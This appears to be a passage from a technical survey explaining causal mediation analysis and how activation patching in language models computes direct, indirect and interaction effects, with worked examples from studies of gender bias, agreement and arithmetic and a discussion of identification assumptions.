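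The manual repeats advice from the statisticians Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart on which pair to report. Researchers who assume a direct effect and want to know whether there is any mediation should report PDE and TIE. Those who assume mediation and want to know whether there is also a direct effect should report PIE and TDE, and those with no prior view can report both pairs. An attention head always has a bypass, but that alone is not a reason to prefer PDE and TIE for language models, because a bypass only guarantees that a direct route exists, as one did for the patient with the aspirin.

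## Computing the effects in a language model

Researchers use the same four outcomes to compute whichever pair of effects they want to report. Two come from ordinary forward passes and two from patched ones, so a language model can produce all four for a single pair of prompts.

### Four forward passes

In the nurse example, let the mediator be one neuron at the position of the profession word. The procedure has four steps:

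1. Run the model on x*, "The nurse said that". Store the mediator's activation, M(x*), and record the outcome, Y(x*).
2. Run the model on x, "The man said that". Store M(x) and record Y(x).
3. Run the model on x* again, but overwrite the mediator with M(x). The outcome is Y(x*, M(x)).
4. Run the model on x again, but overwrite the mediator with M(x*). The outcome is Y(x, M(x*)).

Each effect is then a matter of subtraction:

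| Effect | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Run 2 − run 1 |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Run 4 − run 1 |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Run 3 − run 1 |
| Total direct effect (TDE) | Run 2 − run 3 |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | Run 2 − run 4 |
| Mediated interaction (INT) | Run 1 + run 2 − run 3 − run 4 |

Runs 1 and 2 give the total effect. Adding run 3 gives the pure indirect effect and the total direct effect, while adding run 4 instead gives the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect. Only the interaction requires all four runs.

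If x is the clean prompt and x* the corrupted one, run 3 is denoising and run 4 is noising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that denoising therefore gives the pure indirect effect, while noising gives the total indirect effect. They describe noising as the current default for measuring a component's importance. If the clean prompt is the reference instead, the labels swap.

A quick way to test the code is to overwrite a component with its own stored activation. This should leave the output exactly the same, since Y(x, M(x)) = Y(x). If the output changes, the code is probably patching the wrong place, such as a neighbouring token.

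Runs 1 and 2 are shared by all components, but each component needs its own runs 3 and 4. For N components, that makes 2 + 2N forward passes per pair of prompts, or 290 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A study of only one kind of indirect effect needs 146. Nothing upstream of the mediator changes, so a patched run can resume from the mediator's layer instead of starting again from the text. Approximations such as attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, avoid running the model once per component. Patching every group of components is infeasible, because 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

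### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues brought this method to language models in their study of gender bias. Their 2,873 prompts, such as "The nurse was fired because", used only single-token professions. They excluded words that specify a gender by definition, such as "actress" and "monk", from the total effect.

Their outcome Y is the ratio of the two pronouns' probabilities, with the anti-stereotypical one on top, and they measure each effect as a proportional change in Y:

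- TE = Y(x) / Y(x*) − 1
- PDE = Y(x, M(x*)) / Y(x*) − 1
- PIE = Y(x*, M(x)) / Y(x*) − 1

Vig and colleagues call the second and third the natural direct and natural indirect effects, as Pearl does. For the change from "nurse" to "man", the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They divide by the reference value because Y varies so much from prompt to prompt. When the subject is "man", GPT-2 makes "he" 3 times as probable as "she" with one template and 55 times with another.

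The average total effect in GPT-2 small is 112. In a copy of the network with random weights it is 0.12, so nearly all of the effect comes from training. The average is 129 for professions with a female stereotype and 15 for those with a male one, perhaps because the female stereotypes are stronger.

In this study, "neurons" are the numbers that make up the residual stream at the profession word, not the MLP neurons described earlier. GPT-2 small has 768 of them in the embedding and 768 after each of its 12 layers, or 9,984 in total. Measuring the pure indirect effect of each one on all 2,873 prompts would take nearly 29 million patched runs.

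Vig and colleagues needed different prompts to study attention. They took them from Winobias and Winogender, two existing collections of sentences that test how a model resolves pronouns. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and its two possible continuations are "was caring" and "was screaming". The first makes sense if "she" is the nurse, and the second if "she" is the farmer. The changed input replaces "she" with "he", and Y is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring".

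The mediators here are attention weights, not the outputs of the heads. When a head in the "she" sentence is given its weights from the "he" sentence, it attends to each token as strongly as it did in the "he" sentence, but it still reads the tokens' contents from the "she" sentence. Suppose a head attends to the pronoun equally strongly in both sentences and copies its gender to the output. Patching the head's output would reveal an indirect effect, but patching its weights would not, because they are the same in both runs. The effect of the copied information would instead count as part of the direct effect. Results for attention weights are therefore hard to compare with those of later studies that patch head outputs, such as the work on indirect object identification.

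### Ten heads out of 144

Vig and colleagues found that a few heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 small have much larger indirect effects than the rest. To see how many heads account for the joint effect, they used a greedy search that starts with the head that has the largest indirect effect and repeatedly adds the head that most increases the joint effect. Choosing ten heads this way takes 1,395 joint patches per prompt, which is feasible.

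Patching those ten heads together matches the effect of patching all 144. The first six are all in layers 4 and 5. In the other GPT-2 models tested, between 4 and 8 per cent of the heads were enough to match the full effect, and a network with random weights showed no such concentration. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the joint effect, so a search that picks only heads that increase it can match the full set with few heads.

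The leading heads also attend to different parts of the text. In one example, head 5.10 attends to the person who fits the stereotype, head 5.8 to the words just after that person, and head 4.6 to the other person.

Vig and colleagues ranked the neurons by their individual effects and added them 96 at a time, because a greedy search over neurons would have taken too much computation. The top 4 per cent matched the effect of all the neurons together, and more than half of these were in the embedding or the first layer. Some small set was bound to produce the full effect, because the two prompts differ in a single word. Replacing that word's whole embedding is the same as changing the prompt, and the embedding holds only 7.7 per cent of the neurons.

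### One at a time and all together

The separate indirect effects of the neurons in GPT-2 small sum to 4.0, but patching all the neurons at once gives an effect of 112.3. In GPT-2 XL, the figures are 2.9 and 225.2. The joint effect equals the total effect by construction, because patching every neuron at the profession word leaves no other path for the effect. For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects is within 0.7 to 11.3 per cent of the joint effect, depending on the model. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons combine synergistically, while heads work mostly independently and capture different aspects of the bias.

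It is hard to tell how much of this contrast reflects the network, because the two measurements differ in scale. Independent effects multiply on a ratio scale. If 100 neurons each raised Y by 4 per cent, their separate effects would sum to 4, but their joint effect would be about 50. The average total effect on the Winobias prompts is only 0.25, and multiplying and adding give nearly the same answer for changes that small.

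Vig and colleagues also found that the total effect is close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, both for the top heads individually and for all heads jointly. They had not expected this from such a nonlinear model. They showed that the sum is exact if

Y(x) − Y(x, M(x*)) = Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*)

for every prompt. The left side is the total indirect effect and the right side is the pure indirect effect, so the condition amounts to INT = 0. To check it, they calculated both sides for every head on every Winobias example, divided by Y(x*), and fitted a straight line. The slope was 1.04, the intercept 0.00 and R² 0.78.

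Judging by the slope, the two indirect effects agree well overall. But an R² of 0.78 leaves 22 per cent of the variance unexplained, so they can differ for a particular head on a particular prompt. Vig and colleagues left one outlier off their plot, with a pure indirect effect of 0.60 and a total indirect effect of 1.07. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the generally good agreement to the prompts, in which swapping one pronoun changes the mediator and its bypass only slightly.

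When all the heads are patched at the same time, the indirect effect exceeds the direct effect in every GPT-2 model except the smallest. The direct effect is what remains when the attention weights do not change. Vig and colleagues suggest that some of it comes from the word embeddings, since "he" may make "was caring" less likely regardless of which profession came before it.

These findings held under three other measures of bias, including the difference in probabilities, although the effects were then less concentrated in absolute terms. Two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet, gave similar results for attention. Results for BERT and its relatives, which fill in missing words, depended on how the researchers scored continuations of several words. None of the other models showed the strong role of the embedding in the same form.

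### Singular and plural verbs

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to subject-verb agreement. The reference prompt might be "The athlete", which takes "confuses", and the changed prompt "The athletes", which takes "confuse". Y is the probability of the verb form that is wrong for the reference prompt divided by the probability of the right one. The study used six sentence structures, with 300 prompts for each.

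The total effect, again a proportional change, is between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly follows the subject. A model can reach this range by preferring the right verb form by only 50 to 1 on both prompts, since Y then moves from 1/50 to 50, which gives a total effect of 2,499. Swapping the two prompts would not change this figure, because the right and wrong verb forms swap as well.

Finlayson and colleagues report only pure indirect effects for the mediators, one neuron at a time. In GPT-2, the effects of the leading neurons grow from layer to layer if the verb comes straight after the subject. If other words intervene, even a single adverb as in "The kids gently admire", the effects peak in the embedding and again in the upper-middle layers, then fall to zero at the top. They take this difference as evidence of two mechanisms for agreement.

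Part of the difference may follow from the architecture. Suppose the patched neurons are at the subject. If the verb comes next, the model predicts it directly from the last layer at that position. If other words intervene, the model predicts the verb at a later position, and no attention layer remains to carry information there from the top of the network. The effect would then have to fall to zero, but this would not explain why it peaks in the upper-middle layers.

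Finlayson and colleagues also tried attention heads but got no consistent, interpretable results. Vig and colleagues' finding that effects are concentrated in a few heads therefore does not seem to hold generally when attention weights are patched.

### A sum that is always exact

Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) wanted direct and indirect effects that always add up to the total effect. Their paper, *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, studies how models decide whether one sentence follows from another. "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Mia laughed, but "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" is ambiguous, because they may have pushed it only together. Linguists call a predicate like "laughed", which applies to each member of a group, distributive.

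The reference input has a distributive predicate and the changed input an ambiguous one. Y is the odds that the model rejects the inference, meaning the probability of "does not follow" divided by that of "follows". Ban and colleagues define the effects on a logarithmic scale:

- TE = log [Y(x) / Y(x*)]
- "NDE" = log [Y(x, M(x*)) / Y(x*)]
- "NIE" = log [Y(x) / Y(x, M(x*))]

When we add the last two effects, the mixed outcome Y(x, M(x*)) cancels, leaving the total effect. Ban and colleagues explain that these are a pure direct effect and a total indirect effect, whereas Vig and colleagues had paired two pure effects, which are not guaranteed to sum to the total effect. Ban and colleagues regard this as a potential shortcoming of the earlier definitions. Their own pairing still includes the interaction, as part of the indirect effect.

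Five of the six models they tested had a clearly positive total effect, between 0.31 and 0.86, so an ambiguous predicate multiplied the odds of rejecting the inference by about 1.4 to 2.4. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed this effect, because the models still accepted the inference for almost every ambiguous pair, and only one of them rejected it for any of the 164 pairs. A graded outcome can show that changing the input influences a model even when the model's answer stays the same.

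Ban and colleagues patched each neuron at all tokens at once, which takes less compute than patching token by token. Most neurons had effects near zero, and the middle layers mattered most. One neuron in a large DeBERTa model had an indirect effect of 0.67, out of a total effect of 0.86. Since the direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total, that neuron's direct effect must be about 0.18.

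### Arithmetic in larger models

Testing neurons one by one becomes impractical in models with billions of parameters. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) therefore patched the whole output of an MLP or attention layer at one token. They mainly studied GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, and prompted it with questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?"

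They store activations from a question whose answer is r and patch them into a question whose answer is r′. In the terms used above, the second question is x* and the first is x, so the patched run is run 3. Writing P₀ for a probability before the patch and P₁ for the same probability after it, their indirect effect is

IE = ½ × [(P₁(r) − P₀(r)) / P₀(r) + (P₀(r′) − P₁(r′)) / P₁(r′)]

The first term is the relative rise in the probability of r, and the second is the fall in the probability of r′. Stolfo and colleagues do not calculate a direct effect.

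The largest effects appeared in the first MLP at the two numbers and, at the last token, in the attention layers near the middle of the network and the MLPs around layer 20. This suggests that attention carries the numbers to the end of the question, where the later MLPs compute the answer. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues chose pairs of questions with different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. With these pairs, a component that represents the numbers should still have an effect, but one that represents the answer should not. The later MLPs' share of the total MLP effect, measured on a logarithmic scale across the last token and other positions, fell from 40.2 per cent when the answers could differ to 4.4 per cent when they were the same.

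Some of this fall may come from the formula. When r and r′ are the same, it reduces to ½ × (P₁ − P₀)² / (P₀P₁), and squaring the change shrinks small effects more than large ones. This problem does not arise in two of the comparisons, because r and r′ differ. In those, the later MLPs' share was 8.7 per cent when the model only had to retrieve a number from the prompt, and 4.2 per cent when it had to recall a fact. All these percentages are shares of a sum of separate indirect effects, so they do not measure how much of the total effect passes through the later MLPs.

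### How often studies report a direct effect

Reporting only the indirect effect seems to be the norm. Mueller and colleagues' survey introduces mediation analysis with a formula for the indirect effect but none for the direct effect, and uses the indirect effect to quantify a component's causal influence. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes the total effect as the sum of direct and indirect effects, but it measures only natural indirect effects. *Causality ≠ Invariance* likewise computes an average indirect effect for each attention head.

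*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* and *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, two 2026 studies of models that process both images and text, report a "mediation fraction" for every head. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* runs the model on an image that contains an object (run 2), on the image with the object removed (run 1), and on the image without the object while patching in a head's activation from run 2 (run 3). These three runs are enough to compute the total direct effect, but the pure direct effect and the interaction would need run 4.

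Leaving out the direct effect is reasonable in most of these studies, because their purpose is to rank components and the direct effect helps little with that. Most heads have hardly any influence, so their direct effects are all close to the total effect. The omission matters more when a study also reports what share of a behaviour a component explains, because a single indirect effect is not enough to determine the size of the interaction.

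Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, report total, direct and indirect effects for each layer. Their model, TabPFN v2, is a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, not a language model. They change the input by changing a sensitive attribute in a person's record. In one version only that attribute changes, and in another a language model also edits whatever else it predicts the attribute would affect. The activations come from the residual stream after each layer. Patching the whole stream would leave no path around the patch, so the direct effect would be zero. A layer's direct effect is therefore informative only if the patch leaves out part of the stream.

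Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, also report both kinds of effect. They ask a model whether a photo shows a man or a woman in a given occupation, and change the gender in the question. They define the indirect effect as Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)), which is the total indirect effect, and the direct effect as the rest of the total effect. With a full patch, the rest would be the pure direct effect. But by default they move the activation only 40 per cent of the way from M(x) to M(x*), so the rest also includes some of the effect through the mediator.

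Zhao and colleagues also report a result that is hard to reconcile with the definition. They attribute about a third of the total effect in the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 to the layers of its vision encoder. That encoder processes only the photo, which is the same in both runs, so its activations should be identical and its indirect effect zero. Their layer-by-layer figures therefore need checking before anyone relies on them.

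Some interpretability researchers use "direct effect" in a different sense. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), the direct effect is the part of a component's influence that goes straight down the residual stream to the output, and the indirect effect is the part that goes through later layers. The cause is the patched component, not the prompt. Both parts travel through the component, so Pearl would count both as part of the prompt's indirect effect.

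## Identification assumptions that exact computation makes unnecessary

Epidemiologists cannot carry out runs 3 and 4, so they must infer the average of the mixed outcomes from the data they can collect. Robins and Richardson call a quantity identified if it is a known function of the distribution of those data, so that a large enough study would reveal it. Natural effects are identified only under certain assumptions, one of which researchers still dispute.

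### Testing the same person twice

To observe Y(x, M(x*)) in the smoking trial, an experimenter would have to make someone quit smoking, measure their blood pressure a month later, return them to the start of the trial, make them smoke, and hold their blood pressure at the recorded value. The obstacle is that we can never see the same person under two treatments at the same time, which the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference.

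The total effect faces this obstacle too, but randomisation overcomes it for averages. The average outcome among people assigned to smoke gives E[Y(x)], and the average among those assigned to give up gives E[Y(x*)]. No group in the trial gives the average of Y(x, M(x*)). Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, points out that the experimenter would need to test the same people twice, and that randomising two different groups is no substitute. A crossover trial gives each patient both treatments in turn, but it works only if the first treatment has no lasting effect, so it is unsuitable when the outcome is a heart attack.

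Randomising blood pressure as well as smoking does not identify the natural direct effect. A trial with four arms, one for each combination of smoking and blood pressure, would give the average of Y(x, m) at every level m, and so every controlled direct effect. But the experimenter could not set each smoker's blood pressure to M(x*), because that value is unknown for anyone who is smoking.

### The mediation formula

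Pearl showed that, under certain assumptions, an ordinary two-arm trial is enough:

E[Y(x, M(x*))] = Σₘ E[Y | x, m] · P(m | x*)

The right-hand side takes the average outcome of smokers at each level of blood pressure, and weights it by how common that level is among people who gave up. It contains only quantities that the trial records. Subtracting the average outcome of those who gave up gives the pure direct effect, and exchanging the roles of x and x* leads to the pure indirect effect:

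- PDE = Σₘ (E[Y | x, m] − E[Y | x*, m]) · P(m | x*)
- PIE = Σₘ E[Y | x*, m] · (P(m | x) − P(m | x*))

These are the mediation formulas. The first is a weighted average of controlled direct effects. Suppose a trial produced these figures:

| | Share with high blood pressure | Heart attacks, normal pressure | Heart attacks, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gave up** | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| **Smoked** | 40% | 3% | 6% |

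The overall risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 per cent for people who gave up, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2 per cent for smokers. For smokers with the blood pressure of people who gave up, the formula gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.6 per cent. The total effect is therefore 2.8 percentage points, the pure direct effect is 2.2 and the pure indirect effect is 0.4, which leaves an interaction of 0.2.

The derivation takes five steps, and all but the first need an assumption.

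1. Sort people by the blood pressure they would have after giving up. Somebody for whom M(x*) = m has the mixed outcome Y(x, m), so E[Y(x, M(x*))] = Σₘ E[Y(x, m) | M(x*) = m] · P(M(x*) = m). This is elementary probability.
2. Drop the condition M(x*) = m from the expectation, which leaves Σₘ E[Y(x, m)] · P(M(x*) = m). This step needs **cross-world independence**: a person's outcome as a smoker at blood pressure m must be statistically independent of the blood pressure they would have had after giving up.
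3. Replace E[Y(x, m)] by its average among people who actually smoked, and P(M(x*) = m) by its value among people who actually gave up. This needs **no confounding of the treatment**, meaning that the two groups do not differ in any other relevant way.
4. Among the smokers, replace the average of Y(x, m) by its average in those whose blood pressure was in fact m. This needs **no confounding of the mediator**: nothing else may make smokers with high blood pressure differ from other smokers in their risk of a heart attack. It also needs **positivity**, because there must be some smokers at every level of blood pressure that occurs among people who gave up.
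5. Replace the counterfactuals by the recorded values, which gives Σₘ E[Y | x, m] · P(m | x*). This needs **consistency**: a smoker whose blood pressure was m must have the outcome Y(x, m).

Randomising the treatment takes care of step 3 but not step 4. Age, for instance, raises both blood pressure and the risk of a heart attack. If the study recorded everyone's age, researchers can apply the formula within each age group and average the results, but they can't do this for a common cause they didn't measure.

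Consistency is a stronger assumption than it looks. Robins and Richardson take it to mean that a treatment has the same effect whether a person chose it or had it forced on them, and that other people's treatments don't affect that person's outcome. The assumption is doubtful for blood pressure, because an experimenter might lower it with a pill, a diet or an operation, and each could affect the heart in other ways.

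### The assumption no trial can test

Step 2 is the controversial one, and the example of Ann and Bob, whose average pure direct effect was 1, shows how it can fail. Suppose half of a large population are Anns, who take aspirin when off the drug and whom the drug cures only if they take aspirin. The other half are Bobs, who don't take aspirin when off the drug and whom the drug cures only if they don't take it. On the drug, half of each type take aspirin, for reasons unrelated to their type. A trial then finds a recovery rate of ½ among treated patients who take aspirin, ½ among treated patients who don't, and zero among untreated patients. The mediation formula gives a pure direct effect of ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, but the true effect is 1. If the drug instead cured Anns only without aspirin and Bobs only with it, the trial data would be exactly the same, but the true effect would be zero.

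This trial has no confounding in the usual sense. Randomising aspirin as well would again give a recovery rate of ½ in both treated arms. The formula fails because the aspirin a patient would take without the drug predicts how well the drug works at a given aspirin level. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, note that no data, experimental or otherwise, contain information about this dependence. One of their examples is a workshop for unemployed people that may reduce depression partly by helping them find work. The effects then depend on whether the people it helps most in finding a job are also those whose mood improves most from having one.

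Pearl's model implies cross-world independence. It defines the mediator as M = f_M(X, u_M) and the outcome as Y = f_Y(X, M, u_Y), and it assumes that the background conditions u_M and u_Y are independent of each other. M(x*) = f_M(x*, u_M) varies between people only through u_M, and Y(x, m) = f_Y(x, m, u_Y) varies only through u_Y, so the two are independent even though they belong to different treatments. In this view, cross-world independence amounts to the familiar claim that the mediator and the outcome have no unmeasured common cause.

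Robins and Richardson object that no experiment could check this claim. They prefer a weaker model, introduced by Robins in 1986, whose assumptions only concern counterfactuals under the same treatment. A four-arm trial can test those assumptions. If heart attack rates differ between smokers who were assigned high blood pressure and smokers who developed it, then blood pressure and heart attacks have a common cause. No trial of smoking and blood pressure can test an assumption that links Y(x, m) and M(x*). Positivist critics conclude that claiming to identify untestable quantities is unscientific. Robins and Richardson do not go so far, because many experiments that are possible in principle would be unethical or infeasible, and experiments also rely on untestable assumptions.

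Under the weaker model, the data only bound the pure direct effect. In the invented smoking figures, 3 per cent of people would have a heart attack as smokers with normal blood pressure. All or none of them might be among the 80 per cent whose pressure would be normal after giving up, so they contribute between 0 and 3 points to the mixed outcome. The 6 per cent who would have a heart attack as smokers with high pressure likewise contribute between 0 and 6 points. The average mixed outcome is therefore between 0 and 9 per cent, and subtracting 1.4 puts the pure direct effect between −1.4 and 7.6 points. The mediation formula gave 2.2 points. Robins and Richardson say that their bounds can be quite informative, but here they don't even determine the sign of the effect. The bounds would be much tighter if hardly anyone had high blood pressure after giving up. For the Anns and Bobs, the bounds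 are 0 and 1, which are the true effects in the two versions of the story.

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, describe these bounds as sharp, meaning that the effect could take the extreme values. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, correct this claim. The bounds are valid but not necessarily sharp, so the same data may sometimes justify a narrower range.

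Some defenders of Pearl's model argued that it is hard to think of a realistic case in which the weaker model holds and the stronger one fails. Robins and colleagues answered with a pair of hypothetical studies of river blindness, a disease caused by a parasitic worm. In the first study, people decide for themselves whether to buy the drug ivermectin from local shops. In the second, researchers assign the drug at random. The larvae that the drug kills can provoke an immune reaction that damages the eye, so the second study also provides a clinic that offers a treatment to suppress the reaction. The "treatment" x is being in the second study, x* is being in the first, the mediator is taking ivermectin, and the outcome is poor vision nine months later.

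Some people are more willing than others to accept medical care. In the first study, this willingness affects who takes ivermectin but has no other effect on vision, because there is no clinic. In the second, it affects who accepts the clinic's treatment but not who takes ivermectin, which is random. So neither study has any confounding between ivermectin and vision. But the pure direct effect compares vision with and without a clinic when people take ivermectin as they would in the first study. With a clinic, willingness would then affect both who takes ivermectin and who accepts the clinic's treatment, so the mediation formula gives the wrong answer. An analyst who observed only study, ivermectin use and vision could randomise the first two and still find no sign of a problem.

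This case shows that the objection matters in practice, but not that Pearl's model is inconsistent. An analyst who included readiness in the causal graph as a common cause would see from the model that the formula does not apply. But an analyst might wrongly take an experiment that finds no confounding as proof that there is no such cause. Statisticians have not solved this problem. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, still describe cross-world independence as an assumption that randomisation cannot enforce and data cannot refute. A later section discusses the further complication that arises when the treatment itself affects a common cause of mediator and outcome.

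### The nicotine-free cigarette

Pearl defended natural effects by describing decisions that depend on them, such as whether to develop a version of the drug that causes no headaches. Robins and Richardson noticed that such stories imply an experiment after all. Their own version concerns a cigarette without nicotine. Let N stand for exposure to nicotine and O for exposure to everything else in a cigarette. Ordinary smokers have N = O = 1, and people who give up have N = O = 0. Suppose also that nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances do not affect blood pressure. Then:

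- M(x*) = M(N = 0), because blood pressure depends only on nicotine
- Y(x, m) = Y(O = 1, m), because at a given blood pressure only the other substances matter
- Y(x, M(x*)) = Y(N = 0, O = 1), by substituting the first line into the second

The left side of the last line is a cross-world counterfactual, and the right side is the outcome for someone who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes. Once such cigarettes are on sale, a trial can measure this outcome directly, without manipulating blood pressure. Researchers now often call effects defined this way separable effects.

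Robins and colleagues develop this into a theory of mediation without cross-world counterfactuals. A four-arm trial, with one arm for each combination of N and O, can test the mediation formula's prediction. It can also test whether the average effects follow the supposed routes, in which case O should not change the distribution of blood pressure, and N should not change the risk of a heart attack among people with the same blood pressure. If nicotine and the other substances do act through separate routes, the trial gives the correct pure direct effect even when blood pressure and heart attacks have an unmeasured common cause. In the river blindness case, the corresponding experiment is to open a clinic for people in the first study, without telling them about it until they have decided whether to take ivermectin.

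The argument depends on facts about cigarettes. If nicotine also damaged the heart directly, a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would still be useful, but it would not estimate the pure direct effect. It is also not enough to invent two variables that both equal the treatment and call them its components because, as Robins and colleagues point out, nobody could run a trial that sets them to different values without knowing what they stand for. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, find the approach reasonable for a vaccine in which some constituents produce immunity and others side effects, but more contentious for many other treatments. Until somebody runs the four-arm trial, separable effects may be no easier to learn than natural ones. Breum and colleagues obtain the same bounds for both from two-arm data when the mediator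 and outcome have unmeasured common causes.

### Restating the effects within one world

Nabi and Benkeser take a different route and ask what one would have to know about people to express natural effects without combining two treatments. In one of their examples, the treatment is a vaccine, the mediator is infection and the outcome is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that can follow either. They introduce a marker S, a trait that people have before treatment and that vaccination does not affect. People with S = 0 never become infected, vaccinated or not, and people with S = 1 always become infected if unvaccinated. It follows that S equals M(x*), the infection status a person would have without the vaccine. The pure direct effect is then

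PDE = P(S = 1) · [CDE(1) among people with S = 1] + P(S = 0) · [CDE(0) among people with S = 0]

Each controlled direct effect compares vaccinated with unvaccinated people at the same infection status, so the mixed outcome no longer appears. The mediation formula fails to sort Anns and Bobs in this way. The drug's controlled direct effect is 1 both among Anns with aspirin and among Bobs without it, so the weighted average is also 1, which is the correct answer.

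The conditions are demanding because they require that the vaccine never cause anyone to be infected and that some trait fully determine who would catch the disease. If nobody can measure that trait, the equation can be used to interpret the effect but not to calculate it. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that their conditions are plausible in most settings.

Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Symmetries and Causality*, recover the known mediation formula from a more abstract starting point. They describe a system by its mechanisms, each of which stays the same across some range of situations, and treat a causal question as a new arrangement of mechanisms learned from data. Their aim was to handle data from different sources and times rather than to analyse counterfactuals, but their framework can also express natural direct effects.

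### Taking the assumptions to a network

For a network and a fixed pair of prompts, nothing has to be estimated, because run 4 puts the network into exactly the state that defines Y(x, M(x*)) and so produces the counterfactual itself. Vig and colleagues note that the fundamental problem of causal inference does not arise, because they can generate the model's output under any intervention on the same sentence. A forward pass does not change the weights, so the second run starts from the same state as the first, which a crossover trial in medicine cannot guarantee.

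The code also makes the split that Robins and Richardson ask for. A patched run has two inputs where an ordinary run has one:

- m = mediator(prompt A)
- output = network(prompt B, with the mediator overwritten by m)

Prompt A corresponds to nicotine and prompt B to the other substances in a cigarette. Setting each prompt to x or x* gives the four runs, which amount to a four-arm trial with the same unit in every arm. For cigarettes, the separation of routes is a chemical assumption that might be false, but here the program guarantees it. Prompt A can affect the output only through m, because the code discards everything else from that run, and prompt B cannot affect the mediator's value, because the code overwrites it. A and B are two copies of the whole text rather than two ingredients of it, but they are more than invented labels because the researcher can set them to different values.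 People could smoke nicotine-free cigarettes outside a laboratory, whereas there may be no single text that would put the network into the mixed state produced when A and B differ. A later section discusses whether such a state is meaningful.

**Consistency** holds because the later layers' computation depends only on the numbers they receive, not on whether the head or the researcher put them there. There is also only one way to set an activation to a given list of numbers, whereas there are many ways to lower blood pressure.

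**Confounding of the treatment** cannot occur, because every unit receives both inputs and the researcher chooses them. The prompt change may still alter more than the researcher intended. For example, replacing "nurse" with "man" removes a profession as well as specifying a gender, so the effects reflect both changes.

**No confounding of the mediator** is the assumption most likely to cause misunderstanding, because the mediator and outcome have many common causes in a transformer. For example, the stream that enters layer 9 affects both head 9.9 and, through the bypass, the logits. If a researcher only recorded the head's activations on thousands of prompts and correlated them with the logits, these common causes would distort the result, as age does in the smoking trial. Patching avoids this problem by changing the head's output while leaving everything upstream as it is on prompt B.

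Another way to deal with confounding is to build a model in which every path from the input to the prediction passes through one layer. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) does this by adding a layer of concepts to an existing network, and proves that the concepts and the prediction are then unconfounded by construction. This guarantee does not extend to a single head in an ordinary transformer, but a researcher who patches the head does not need it.

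**Positivity** fails completely in an unmodified network, which always produces the same activation for a given prompt. The value M(x*) therefore never occurs under x unless it equals M(x). In a human study, this would prevent researchers from estimating the effect, because they would have no data on what happens under x when the mediator has its x* value. Patching creates that combination, so researchers can compute the effect without positivity. The assumption is still needed when a method has to learn which mediator values are possible. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* lists it as a condition because a fitted model supplies the alternative concept values during training.

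**Cross-world independence** holds trivially for a single prompt, because M(x*) is then a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. Across many prompts it is usually false, because a sentence's wording affects both a head's output on the corrupted version and how the rest of the network responds on the clean one. This doesn't matter if the researcher computes Y(x, M(x*)) for each prompt and then averages the results. But applying the mediation formula to recorded activations could give a wrong answer, because the formula assumes independence.

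Some work on networks still borrows the assumption from human studies. *CausalPrune* (2026), a method for discarding image tokens that a vision-language model does not need, assumes cross-world independence to prove that its natural direct and indirect effects are identified. It also uses the assumption to justify adding the pure direct and pure indirect effects to obtain the total effect, which does not follow. In the earlier worked example, the independence holds because the mediator's reference value is a constant, yet the interaction keeps the two pure effects from adding up to the total. Whether there is an interaction depends on how the network combines its inputs, not on whether the effects are identified.

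### Access and rounding errors

Exact computation requires that the researcher can read and overwrite activations. Anyone can do this with a model that has public weights and is small enough to run. If a company offers its model only as an online service, outsiders can send it both prompts and compare the answers, which gives the total effect if the service reports the probabilities they need. They cannot perform runs 3 and 4, so they cannot compute the direct and indirect effects any more than an epidemiologist can, though company staff still can. Outsiders could test a similar open model instead, but they would have to assume that the two models work alike, which is the kind of assumption that exact computation makes unnecessary.

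The computation is also not exact. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. On graphics processors, this order can vary with the hardware, the software version or the number of prompts processed together, so the same prompt can give slightly different logits. The differences are usually tiny, but so are the effects of most heads, and the interaction combines the errors of four runs. Larger differences can occur in models that send each token to only a few of many subnetworks, because a rounding error can change which subnetworks are chosen when their scores are close.

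Researchers can measure this noise by repeating run 1 or by patching a component with its own activation, and should not interpret effects of the same size. Higher precision and a fixed batch size reduce the noise. Researchers also need to switch off dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. Randomness matters more when the outcome is sampled text instead of a number computed from the logits. A later section discusses this case.

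The table below gives the status of each assumption for a network whose activations the researcher can overwrite.

| Assumption | Status in human studies | Status in a network |
|---|---|---|
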